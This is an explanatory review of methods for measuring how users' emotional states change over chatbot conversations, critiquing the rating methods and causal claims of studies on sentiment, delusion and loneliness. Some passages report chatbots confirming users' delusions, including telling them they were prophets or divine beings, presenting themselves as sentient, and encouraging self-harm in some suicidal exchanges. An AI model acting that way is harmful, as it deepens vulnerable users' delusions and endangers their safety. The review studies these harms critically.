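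Small changes may be hard to reproduce even when individual scores are fairly stable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports three rounds of scoring for eight successive versions of each of 39 tables. Versions received the same score in all three rounds 69% of the time, but the three rankings of a table's versions barely agreed. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, averaged 0.36, compared with about 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. Tied scores may have affected the figure, and successive versions probably differed little, as neighbouring messages in a conversation often do.

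### Measurement invariance over a conversation

A score has measurement invariance over a conversation if users in the same true state receive the same score on average at every turn. A 6 at turn 2 then means the same as a 6 at turn 40. Without invariance, the difference between scores at two turns mixes changes in the user with changes in what the score means.

*Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) explains that strict invariance is difficult to establish for text because language evolves and modern models represent the same word differently depending on its context. The paper uses an older technique that gives each word a fixed numerical representation. This makes the procedure more stable, but it represents a sincere "I'm fine" the same way as a bitter one.

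Questionnaire researchers have a standard series of tests for invariance. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of repeated persuasive conversations with AI, applies them to two questionnaires that 770 people answered on four occasions. Configural invariance requires the same questions to group together each time. Metric invariance also requires each question's relationship to the trait to be equally strong each time. Scalar invariance adds that people with the same level of the trait must give the same average answers each time. Researchers need scalar invariance to compare averages over time, and both questionnaires met this requirement.

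These tests need several questions on each occasion, so a developer with one distress score per message can't use them. Separate scores for fear, hopelessness and agitation would make the tests possible. The developer should probably get each score in a separate call, since Sunkavalli found that this roughly halved the tendency of sub-scores to reflect one general impression.

Developers can also test the rater directly, for example by shuffling the messages within each of many conversations and scoring them again. Each message is then equally likely to appear anywhere in its conversation, so the average score should be the same at every position, and any remaining trend comes from the rater. However, shuffling makes conversations incoherent, which may affect the rater's scores. The test also misses biases related to length and topic, because a message keeps its length and topic when it is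 moved.

Another test is to score each message alone and with the earlier transcript, then plot the difference by turn. A constant difference doesn't affect the measured change, but one that grows with each turn creates a slope in at least one set of scores. The comparison doesn't show which set is right, because a message like "Shorter, please" is hard to interpret without context. To find out, the developer needs human labels for early and late messages.

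In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models rate how strongly simulated students with ADHD showed symptoms in 28-message conversations. The researchers gave the models only separate four-message segments, so the context didn't grow as the conversation went on. The reliability of a single model's ratings was 0.90. But the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over the conversations in which the researchers didn't intervene, and such a wide spread of scores raises the reliability coefficient, as in Zhu's simulations. The same models might agree much less about a change of 2 points.

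The most direct test is to insert changes of known size into transcripts. A developer could write pairs of messages that human readers place 2 points apart on the distress scale, and insert each pair at turn 2 and at turn 40 in otherwise identical transcripts. The rater should find the same difference within pairs at both turns, and give the same message the same average score at both. If the rater's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 point, scoring 200 messages at both turns would measure the average change in score between turns with a standard error of 0.1 points.

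Tests of automatic raters on neutral conversations should use fixed texts, because simulated users can drift. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), language models played patients and completed a symptom questionnaire several times during a neutral dialogue. Symptom scores rose for four of the five models. A developer who assumed that the simulated user had stayed the same might blame the rater for the change.

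### The reliability left in a change score

Kishore's simulated figure of 0.74 for a single call is close to the 0.72 from Sunkavalli's real essays, so it is a plausible reliability for a turn score. If the start and end scores both have this reliability, are equally spread out, and correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the change score is (0.74 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.48. A developer who used the run-to-run figure of 0.93 instead would get 0.86, and would set the general assistant's threshold for reliable change at 1.6 points rather than 3.2.

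The table applies the formula to several of Kishore's designs, on the assumption that the true states at the start and end correlate at 0.68. The observed correlation therefore rises as measurement error shrinks.

| Scores averaged for each message | Calls | Reliability of one turn score | Reliability of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt, one run | 1 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One model, one prompt, five runs | 5 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
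| Two models, two prompts, one run each | 4 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Three models, four prompts, one run each | 12 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

None of these designs removes a bias that all the models share, such as a bias toward longer messages. The figures could also be too low if a model makes the same error in rating a user at the start and at the end, or too high because Kishore's design never varies the user's words. To include error from the wording, a developer would need several messages from the same person in the same state. The developer could, for example, ask volunteers to describe their feelings in three ways within a few minutes.

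## Evidence from logs of real conversations

Researchers with large logs can measure even a small average change precisely, so bias is a bigger problem for them than random error. Users choose when to start and end a conversation, and a log contains no record of how they would have felt without the AI.

### Anthropic's study of emotional conversations

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of how people use its assistant, Claude, for emotional and personal needs. The company started with about 4.5 million conversations from free and paid accounts and removed those in which people were producing content such as stories or blog posts. It kept the 131,484 (2.9%) in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay.

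To measure change, Anthropic excluded roleplay and used only conversations with at least six user messages. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the sentiment of the first three and the last three messages as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. Anthropic converted these labels to a scale from −1 to +1, in steps of 0.5.

Sentiment rose slightly on average. In Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), the distribution of changes has a single peak near zero and leans slightly positive, and the most common outcome was no change. Anthropic wrote that "the absence of clear negative spirals is reassuring" and that Claude generally seems to avoid reinforcing negative emotional patterns.

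### The rater and its benchmarks

Anthropic tested the rater on three public collections of labelled text. The rater agreed with the labels on 92.4% of film reviews from IMDB, 84.1% of short texts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and 67.6% of tweets from TweetEval. The first two collections contain only positive and negative texts, so they don't test whether the rater recognises neutral messages. This matters because many users probably become less upset without becoming cheerful. TweetEval does include neutral tweets, and the best system Anthropic cites scored 73.4% on that collection.

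If a third of the labels were independent random errors, about half of the conversations whose tone never changed would appear to shift. The real error is probably smaller. Anthropic's staff reviewed the mismatches and found that most came from a difference in definition, because the rater scores the tone of the language, while the benchmark labels often record the writer's opinion of something. But a change score also depends on the rater treating early and late chat messages alike, and none of the benchmarks tests that.

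Ratings that focus on tone can count harmful changes as improvements. Anthropic tells the rater to ignore the subject of a message completely, and gives "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. A user who moved from despair to a calm acceptance of suicide would therefore count as improving, as would a user whose delusions made them more and more elated.

### Other explanations for the rise

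Whether Claude reinforces negative feelings depends on how users would have felt without it. Suppose users' sentiment rose by 0.1 points during a half-hour conversation with Claude, but would have risen by 0.2 if they had spent that time doing something else. Claude would then have slowed their recovery, even though the log shows an improvement.

Some recovery of this kind is likely because users' moods regress to the mean. Random rater error could also produce regression to the mean, but this is a less likely explanation because Anthropic selected conversations by type, not by how negative they were at the start.

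Another explanation, which Anthropic raises in a footnote, is that users may describe a problem in their early messages and then discuss it in more neutral language. The rater's instructions strengthen this effect because they require it to label any message without clear signs of emotion as neutral. If one conversation in five moved from negative to neutral only because the user had turned to practical matters, the average would rise by 0.1 points. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) also reports that users' sentiment rose within conversations, but the chatbot's rose faster, which suggests that the usual course of a conversation explains part of the rise.

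Using the average of a user's first three messages as the baseline can also understate change, because the user has already read two replies from Claude by the third message. Suppose a user's first message scores −0.5, the first reply comforts them, and every later message scores 0. The baseline is then −0.17, so the measured improvement is 0.17 points instead of 0.5. If the first reply instead upset the user and their score stayed lower, this baseline would understate the harm by two thirds. Using only the first message would avoid this problem, but a single message gives a noisier score.

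The six-message minimum also leaves out users who quickly got what they needed and users who left after a hurtful reply, which could bias the average in either direction.

The scale is also coarse. If the rater gives each block of three messages a single label, the smallest change it can record is half a point, a quarter of the scale. Many users who felt slightly better or slightly worse would then be recorded as unchanged, which may be one reason that result was so common.

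Despite these problems, the study is evidence that Claude doesn't often drive users into open despair. If it did, many conversations would show large falls in sentiment, but Anthropic found few large changes in either direction. The study offers little reassurance beyond that. Anthropic states that it measured language in single conversations and not emotional states, that it cannot make causal claims about real-world outcomes, and that it did not study delusions, extreme use or changes in the same user over time.

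### Harms that a centred distribution can hide

A person can get worse from day to day even if every conversation ends more positively than it began. Suppose a lonely user's sentiment rises from −0.2 to −0.1 on Monday, from −0.3 to −0.2 on Tuesday and from −0.4 to −0.3 on Wednesday. Each conversation shows an improvement of 0.1, although the user starts each day 0.1 lower than the day before. Anthropic's sample averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user in any category, which kept a few heavy users from dominating the results but left almost no way to detect such a decline.

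Rare harms also barely change an average. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched for them directly in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's view of reality. It rated this potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. Even if sentiment had fallen by a full point in each of these, the average over all 1.5 million would have fallen by less than 0.001 points.

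A sentiment score could easily rise while a user's beliefs become less accurate. Sharma and colleagues grouped by theme the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and in most groups the potential grew as the conversation went on. In some conversations, Claude told users that they really were prophets or divine beings, and the users made increasingly grand claims. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

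OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures significantly. For example, a classifier that wrongly flagged one more user in a thousand would raise the first estimate from 0.07% to 0.17%.

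### OpenAI's study of heavy users

Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed individual users over time in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They wrote 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers about a conversation. Some questions are about the user, such as whether they are seeking emotional support or would rather talk to the chatbot than to people. Others are about the assistant, such as whether it uses pet names. The team ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. A positive answer means that the conversation contains an emotional cue, but it is not a score for how the user feels.

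OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains that emotional use is concentrated in so few users that its effects may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages. Phang and colleagues therefore focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. They selected everyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day of the study, and compared them with randomly chosen voice users. Even among the roughly 6,000 heavy users whose conversations were mostly in English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional use, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

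The researchers also ran a survey, which received 4,076 responses, and compared it with the classifiers' results. About 400 heavy users had both survey answers and classifier results. According to the classifiers, those who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection for it and sought support from it more often. This is evidence that the classifiers can distinguish between groups of users. It provides little evidence that they can detect changes in a user, because the researchers surveyed people in a single period and could not check whether users' attitudes shifted when their classifier results did.

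Phang and colleagues measured change in heavy users with at least 14 days of use. For each user, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a given classifier, then fitted a straight line to those daily shares. The line was flat or falling for most users and rising for a small group.

Users entered the study on a day when they had sent an unusually large number of messages. If people also write more emotionally on such days, their later messages should be less emotional because of regression to the mean. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing users this way may bias the results. The downward slopes are therefore weak evidence that people become less emotionally involved with ChatGPT over time.

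The rising slopes are hard to interpret too, because chance alone would produce some. Suppose a user has three conversations a day for 14 days, and each has a 10% chance of triggering a classifier. Even if the user doesn't change, a line fitted to the daily trigger rate will typically rise or fall by about 15 percentage points between the first day and the last. Some users may really have become more attached to ChatGPT, but Phang and colleagues say they lacked the information to tell whether the model or events in the users' lives were responsible.

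### Chat logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many of them were members of a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and two of the people account for nearly half of the messages.

The researchers defined 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a delusion, romantic interest, suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. The language model Gemini 3 Flash read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code applied. It agreed moderately with the majority of human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.566), about as well as the raters agreed with each other. But in a check of 280 randomly chosen items, the model applied a code 49 times, and the human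 majority agreed with only 19 of these. Some of the study's reported percentages are therefore probably too high.

The model classified 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient. The researchers checked every message that the model flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. Moore and colleagues note that such topics could prolong conversations or result from heavy use.

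A developer who wanted to use these patterns as warning signs, for instance by flagging users whose delusional language increases, would need to know how often such an increase leads to harm. The developer can't estimate this from the 19 logs, because everyone in the sample had reported harm and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. People whose language changed in the same way but who weren't harmed had no reason to send in their logs.

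Suppose one user in 10,000 comes to harm, and delusional language increases in 95% of these cases. Among a million users, 95 would be harmed and show the increase. Its value as a warning sign depends on how often it also appears among users who are not harmed, including novelists, role-players and people going through a brief strange phase.

| Unharmed users with an increase | Number in a million users | Share of all users with an increase who come to harm |
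|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

The harmed users' logs would look the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to choose people without knowing their outcomes, collect their logs, and later find out how they fared. Moore and colleagues write that their codes describe what happened to their participants and should not be used to separate delusional logs from others.

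### What logs can show about change

Logs are good evidence of how common a pattern is and of the order in which things happened. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs to test whether chatbots influenced users or only echoed them. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades from turn to turn. The model fitted the logs much better when it allowed influence in both directions than when only users could influence chatbots. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots had a weaker, longer-lasting effect on users. The largest cumulative effect was that of chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones.

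"Influence" here means only that a chatbot's earlier messages help predict the user's next message, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove causation, since something outside the conversation could affect both the chatbot's messages and the user's.

Labelling errors could also create the appearance of influence. The rater missed about a fifth of the user messages that most human raters considered delusional. If it misses one but correctly labels a chatbot reply that echoes the delusion, the reply's label contains information about the user's belief that the user's label lacks. The reply's label then helps predict the user's next message, even if the reply had no effect on the user. The rater also reads the three preceding messages for context, so a delusional reply may make the rater more likely to label the next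 user message as delusional. The statistical model treats all the labels as correct, which Mehta and colleagues list as a limitation.

Comparisons between groups in a log raise a different problem, because users choose their own groups. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers detected emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. They suspect that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Their 981-person trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, found no clear evidence that talking aloud makes people more emotional with an AI.

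Comparing the same platform before and after a change doesn't fully solve this problem. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They don't attribute the rise to the new models, because different people may have begun to leave ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

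An outage that ends thousands of conversations at the same moment can make a log more informative, because the final scores no longer depend on users' decisions to leave. A developer could compare these conversations with others of similar length to estimate how much of the usual rise in sentiment occurs because people leave once they feel better. This comparison can't show how users would have felt if they had never opened the chat.

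## Experiments that also asked people how they felt

A log can't show whether users whose messages became calmer also felt calmer. Researchers have to ask them, ideally before and after the conversation, and check whether the people whose text changed most also reported the largest changes. This tests validity, which is whether a measure tracks what it is supposed to track. Even a valid measure can do badly on this test if the scores are unreliable.

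### How noise weakens a correlation

Random errors make both sets of scores more spread out but don't make them vary together. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose change measured from text has a reliability of 0.48, as calculated earlier for a single call per message, self-reported change has a reliability of 0.5, and the true changes correlate at 0.8. The observed correlation would then be 0.8 × √(0.48 × 0.5) = 0.39. A researcher might conclude that text accounts for only 15% (0.39²) of the differences in how people changed, when the true figure is 64% (0.8²). Even if the true changes correlated perfectly, the observed correlation would be only 0.49.

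Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but they need the right reliabilities. Using the run-to-run figure of 0.86 for text change would give an estimate of 0.59 instead of 0.8. Errors that the two measures share raise the observed correlation. For example, a user who wants to seem grateful may both write cheerfully and report feeling better, even if their mood hasn't changed.

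Two ways of self-reporting change don't agree very well either. *Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings* (Meyer, Richter and Raspe, 2013) analysed questionnaires from patients on a three-week rehabilitation programme. Patients rated their sleep, physical functioning and bodily symptoms at the start and the end, and about half of them also judged directly how much each had changed. The difference between the two ratings correlated at 0.37 to 0.48 with the direct judgement. A developer who asks "Do you feel better?" may therefore get a different answer from one who subtracts two mood ratings. A correlation of 0.4 between change measured from text and self-reported change would be about as high as the correlation between these two kinds of self-report.

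### Happiness after chatting and after journaling

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* compared 334 people who chatted with GPT-4 with 193 who wrote journal entries. The chat group had three conversations of about five minutes, each on a randomly chosen topic such as gratitude, guilt or a time they had felt depressed. The journal group wrote for about a minute on each topic. Everyone rated their current happiness from 0 to 100 after each conversation or entry. The chat group rated their happiness higher on nine of the twelve topics compared, and the difference was largest on the negative topics.

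The paper doesn't mention random assignment, and the two groups differed. The chat group was 43% women with an average age of 45, while the journal group was 62% women with an average age of 37. The larger advantage on negative topics remained after adjustment for age, gender, education and depression. The chat group's first messages were similar in length and sentiment to the journal entries, which suggests that the two groups approached the task in much the same way.

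Timing is a more serious problem. People in the journal group rated their happiness right after describing a painful memory, while people in the chat group had several minutes to recover from it. The delay could explain part of the difference.

The study can't show whether people whose messages became more positive also became happier, because participants didn't rate their happiness just before each conversation. GPT-4 scored the sentiment of each message from 0 to 10. Scores for users' messages rose by 0.94 points per exchange on negative topics and fell by 0.37 on positive ones. The assigned topics could explain much of this pattern. A cheerful person who has to describe feeling depressed will write a negative first message, and their tone will probably return to normal as the conversation continues.

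The researchers did relate text to the happiness ratings. Their model can be written as

predicted happiness = constant + 2.20 × (first − 5) + 0.55 × (middle − first) + 0.97 × (last − first)

where "first", "middle" and "last" are the sentiment of the user's first message, the average of the middle ones and the last one. The final bracket is an ordinary change score. The researchers interpret each bracket as an emotional surprise, meaning the gap between the sentiment a person expected to express and what they wrote. But collecting the terms gives

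predicted happiness = constant + 0.68 × first + 0.55 × middle + 0.97 × last

All three weights are positive, which suggests that people who wrote more positively throughout were happier afterwards. If happiness depended only on the change in sentiment, the first message would have a negative weight, because a lower start means a larger rise.

This is still evidence that text contains information about how people feel. The model's predictions from the journal entries correlated at 0.47 with people's average happiness, but its predictions for single conversations were typically off by about 23 points out of 100.

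### Who influences whom

The researchers also used a cross-lagged model, which tests whether each side's earlier sentiment score predicts the other side's later one. The model predicted the sentiment of each user message from the sentiment of the user's previous message, with a weight of 0.21, and the chatbot's previous message, with a weight of 0.35. Users' messages also helped predict the sentiment of the chatbot's messages, with a weight of 0.35. The chatbot's share of the explained variation in user sentiment rose from 46% on positive topics to 69% on negative ones.

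Rating errors can make such a model show influence where there is none, as they can in Mehta and colleagues' model of delusional conversations. Suppose the tone of a user's writing stays the same throughout a conversation but differs between conversations, with a variance of 1. The rater's error on the user's short messages also has a variance of 1. The chatbot copies the user's tone, and the rater scores its longer replies more accurately, with an error variance of 0.5. The best prediction of the user's next score then gives a weight of 0.25 to the user's previous score and 0.5 to the chatbot's. The chatbot changed nothing, but it seems to have twice the influence of the user's own previous message because its score is a more accurate measure of the user's tone.

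The weights in this example are close to the study's 0.21 and 0.35. The weights alone therefore can't establish that the chatbot had an influence, though it may have had one. Researchers could test influence directly by randomly varying how positive the chatbot's replies are and asking users how they feel afterwards.

### Averages that agree and individuals who may not

In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a large technology company discussed a stressful situation at work with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot asked them 11 questions designed to help them see the situation differently. The employees rated their stress about the situation from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The happiness study lacked such before-and-after ratings.

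Average stress fell from 3.38 to 3.09, a drop of 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.83. The drop is small compared with the differences between people. The reported test statistics imply that about 57 of the 100 people gave the same rating both times, and some of the others reported more stress afterwards.

A sentiment classifier, a stress classifier and a language model that rated stress from 1 to 5 each scored the users' messages in the first, middle and last third of each conversation. All three showed less stress or negative sentiment in the last third than in the first. The sentiment classifier and the language model also showed a fall between the first and middle thirds, but the stress classifier showed no clear change.

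Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the three raters' scores as convergent evidence for the fall in self-reported stress, but they compared only averages. They don't report whether the people whose messages became calmer were the ones who felt less stressed. Both averages would improve even if 50 people felt a point calmer but wrote as before, while the other 50 wrote more calmly but felt the same.

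The chatbot's script is a reason to doubt the match. The first seven questions are about the situation, the most troubling thought, and the resulting feelings and behaviour. The last four are about whether the trigger justifies such strong feelings, how it could be a challenge and not a threat, and what opportunities it offers. Anyone who answers these questions cooperatively will sound less stressed near the end. The three raters read the same answers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation that people felt better.

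The researchers could run a more informative test with the data they already have by correlating each person's text change with their change in self-reported stress. The correlation is unlikely to be high. The reported standard deviations imply that stress before and after correlated at about 0.60. Given that correlation, if a single stress rating has a reliability of 0.7, the change between two ratings has a reliability of only about 0.25. If text change has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation would be at most √(0.25 × 0.5) = 0.35, even if text followed stress perfectly. A hundred people would probably be enough to detect a correlation of that size, but not to measure it precisely.

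*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) compared each participant's text score with their self-report, although it studied a skill and not a mood. In the experiment, 968 people tried to comfort a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Participants then rated how well they had done, and another language model rated their messages.

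The two ratings were almost unrelated. Text scores explained 2.7% of the variation in people's own ratings of how much they had encouraged the other person to talk, and less than 0.1% of the variation in their ratings of how well they had shown understanding. Measurement noise is unlikely to account for this. Even if both measures had a reliability of only 0.5, the true correlation for showing understanding would be below about 0.06. Yet the automatic rater agreed well with human readers about which conversations were more empathic, with a rank correlation of 0.75 across 150 conversations. An automatic rater can therefore judge a text much as other readers do, even when its scores barely predict how the writer sees it. People may judge their own stress more accurately than their own skill, so text scores could match self-ratings of mood more closely.

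### What a second group adds

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had 60 adults from a university community use a chatbot for stress every two days for four weeks. In one arm, the chatbot could use sleep, heart rate and activity data from a ring the user wore. In the other, it remembered only earlier conversations. At each session, users recalled a stressful situation, wrote about it, rated their mood, chatted, and rated their mood again.

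Mood improved in both arms. Using a model, the researchers estimated that at the start of the study, pleasantness ratings on a scale from 1 to 9 were about 0.5 points higher after a chat than before it in the ring arm, compared with 0.8 points in the other arm. People in both arms also became less tense. The size of the overall shift in mood did not differ significantly between the arms.

The second arm shows that people's mood improves similarly without the ring data. If the study had lacked that arm, readers might well have credited the improvement to the chatbot's access to bodily data, especially since one participant reported feeling their heartbeat slow down after an exercise the chatbot had suggested.

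The study doesn't show that chatting improved users' mood, because both arms used a chatbot. Users first rated their mood just after recalling something stressful, so it was probably lower than usual and likely to recover anyway. To measure the effect of chatting, Shimgekar and colleagues would need a third arm in which people recall a stressful situation, write about it and then spend the same amount of time on something other than chatting. The ring recorded heart rates about 4 beats per minute lower during chats than in the hour before or after, but this is weak evidence that chatting helps, because people usually sit still while they type.

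The comparison between the two arms is also limited. The researchers did not assign people at random, and the ring arm started its sessions in a better mood, which left less room for improvement. With 30 people in each arm, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect of the ring.

Over the four weeks, the ring arm improved more than the other arm on a standard questionnaire about perceived stress, scored from 0 to 40, although its average improvement within sessions was smaller. Its average score fell from 23.9 to 20.5, while the other arm's fell from 22.4 to 21.6. The difference between the two trends was not statistically significant, although the ring arm's fall was significant on its own and the other arm's wasn't. Shimgekar and colleagues also note that the ring arm started higher and may have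 regressed to the mean. Neither the within-session difference nor the four-week difference is clear enough to support a conclusion about the ring, but the pattern illustrates why measuring improvement within conversations can't replace measuring it over longer periods.

### A month compared with a conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 981-person trial that accompanied OpenAI's study of heavy users. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. Each condition paired a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use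 of it.

Fang and colleagues predicted each outcome at week four from the condition and the person's starting score, which avoids the problems of comparing raw change scores. After adjustment for daily use, people who had personal conversations ended slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics. Voice users ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users.

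The analysis adjusted for daily use and starting scores, which weakens these comparisons. Participants assigned to the engaging voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Because the assignment affected daily use, adjusting for it can make the groups less comparable. Dependence and problematic use were first measured after a week of chatting, so adjusting for those scores removes any effect that had already appeared.

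Loneliness fell slightly on average, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the fall. Participants who chatted longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but they chose how long to chat, so the study can't show that longer use caused this.

The trial measured changes in loneliness over a month, not within a conversation. Participants spent about two and a half hours in total with the chatbot, and their starting loneliness strongly predicted their final loneliness. Any relief after a daily chat could wear off, or the chats could replace time with friends. To check whether a text score follows momentary mood, a developer needs to compare it with mood ratings from just before and after the chat. Finding out whether repeated chats reduce loneliness requires a trial that lasts weeks and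 includes a group without a chatbot.

### Deciding which individuals changed

Two studies went beyond averages and classified individuals with the reliable change index, but they estimated the measurement error in different ways.

In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people had three conversations. Some received feedback from an AI coach after the first two, some watched short videos, some had both, and a control group had neither. The researchers estimated the error in the scores from how much the control group's scores varied between conversations. They also accounted for the final score having less error than the starting score, because it averaged two conversations instead of using one.

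Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, randomly assigned 400 people to either a 12-minute conversation about intellectual humility (recognizing that one's beliefs may be wrong) or an unrelated chat. Participants answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7 before and after. The researchers estimated measurement error from Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the six questions in one sitting.

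| Group | Reliably improved | Reliably declined |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy: control | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Empathy: videos | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Empathy: AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| Empathy: coach and videos | 26.3% | 0.4% |
| Humility: control | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Humility: treatment | 14.5% | 1.0% |

In the empathy control group, 4.5% of people passed in either direction, close to the 5% expected from chance. This is partly because Kumar and colleagues used the same group to estimate the error.

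Cronbach's alpha can make the threshold for reliable change too low or too high. Its estimate of error leaves out anything that shifts all six answers on one occasion, such as a passing mood, which makes the threshold too low. But the estimate includes lasting quirks in how people answer, which makes the threshold too high. For example, someone who always misreads the third question will do so both times, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the mistake, but it still adds to the estimated error.

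The second effect seems to have been stronger in the humility study. Mahjabin and Baten calculated from an alpha of 0.864 that change scores should have a standard error of 0.40, which gives a threshold of 0.78 points. But change scores in the control group had a standard deviation of only 0.34. A threshold based on that would be about 0.67, and more people in both groups would have counted as changed. The lower threshold may be too low, because people answered the same questions twice within about 15 minutes and could have remembered their first answers.

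The rate of improvement tripled partly because the average gain was 0.19 points larger in the treated group. If everyone in the control group had gained that much more, and change scores were normally distributed, the share above the threshold would have risen from about 2% to about 6%. The wider spread of changes in the treated group, with a standard deviation of 0.45, is better evidence that people responded differently from one another.

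Self-reports can also change because people learn which answer sounds right. The chatbot taught participants to revise their beliefs in light of evidence, and they then answered a questionnaire about whether they do so. The average gain remained two weeks later, but participants may have remembered the lesson without changing how they think.

The choice of error estimate could matter far more for turn scores than it did in the humility study. If a developer used a run-to-run reliability of 0.9 when the reliability across new messages was only 0.5, about 38% of people who did not change would count as changed. A control group that writes new messages over the same length of time would reveal this error. The group's scores would also include ordinary changes of mood, so a user who passed a threshold based on them would have changed more than people usually do in that time without the AI.

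## Evidence from simulated users

Researchers can use simulated users to test the effects of encouraging delusions, which would be unethical to try on vulnerable people. They can also replay a conversation from the same message with a different reply. However, a simulated user has its own tendencies, which can make its scores rise or fall regardless of what the AI under test writes.

### The DelusionScore study

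*AI Psychosis* used simulated users built from people's Reddit posting histories. The at-risk group came from 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and depersonalization (feeling detached from oneself). Most of the controls came from forums on subjects such as cooking and physics. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, played each person. Before every message, it received five of the person's posts, the conversation so far, and an instruction to reply in that person's style. It talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two small open models, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B.

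The researchers scored the simulated users' messages with DelusionScore, a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a text is delusion-related. They trained and tested the classifier on 3,000 posts, half from each kind of forum, and labelled each post only by its forum. In another condition, they gave the AI the score of the at-risk user's latest message before each reply.

| AI under test | At-risk users: mean score | At-risk users: slope | Controls: mean score | Controls: slope | At-risk users when the AI knows the score: slope |
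|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | +0.021 | 0.37 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
| Llama-8B | 0.72 | +0.018 | 0.38 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | 0.74 | +0.020 | 0.37 | −0.012 | −0.017 |

The researchers conclude that conversations with AI can amplify delusion-related language, and that telling the AI the score can reduce or reverse this effect.

### A steep slope on a scale that ends at 1

The study's "34 turns" apparently counts both speakers, since its sample conversations contain 17 user messages and 17 replies. With 17 user messages, a mean of 0.75 and a slope of 0.021, the fitted line runs from 0.58 to 0.92. With 34 user messages, it would run from 0.40 to 1.10, although no score can exceed 1. The scores printed for the sample at-risk user give a slope of 0.022 per user message, and those for the sample control give −0.012, both close to the reported averages.

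The longer runs are still hard to explain. For 50-turn conversations with Qwen-8B, the study reports a mean of 0.76 and a slope of 0.023, so a straight line through the 25 user messages would rise from 0.48 to 1.04. The line for the 20-turn run starts at 0.64, although the planned length of a conversation shouldn't affect its first message. A straight line probably describes these scores poorly.

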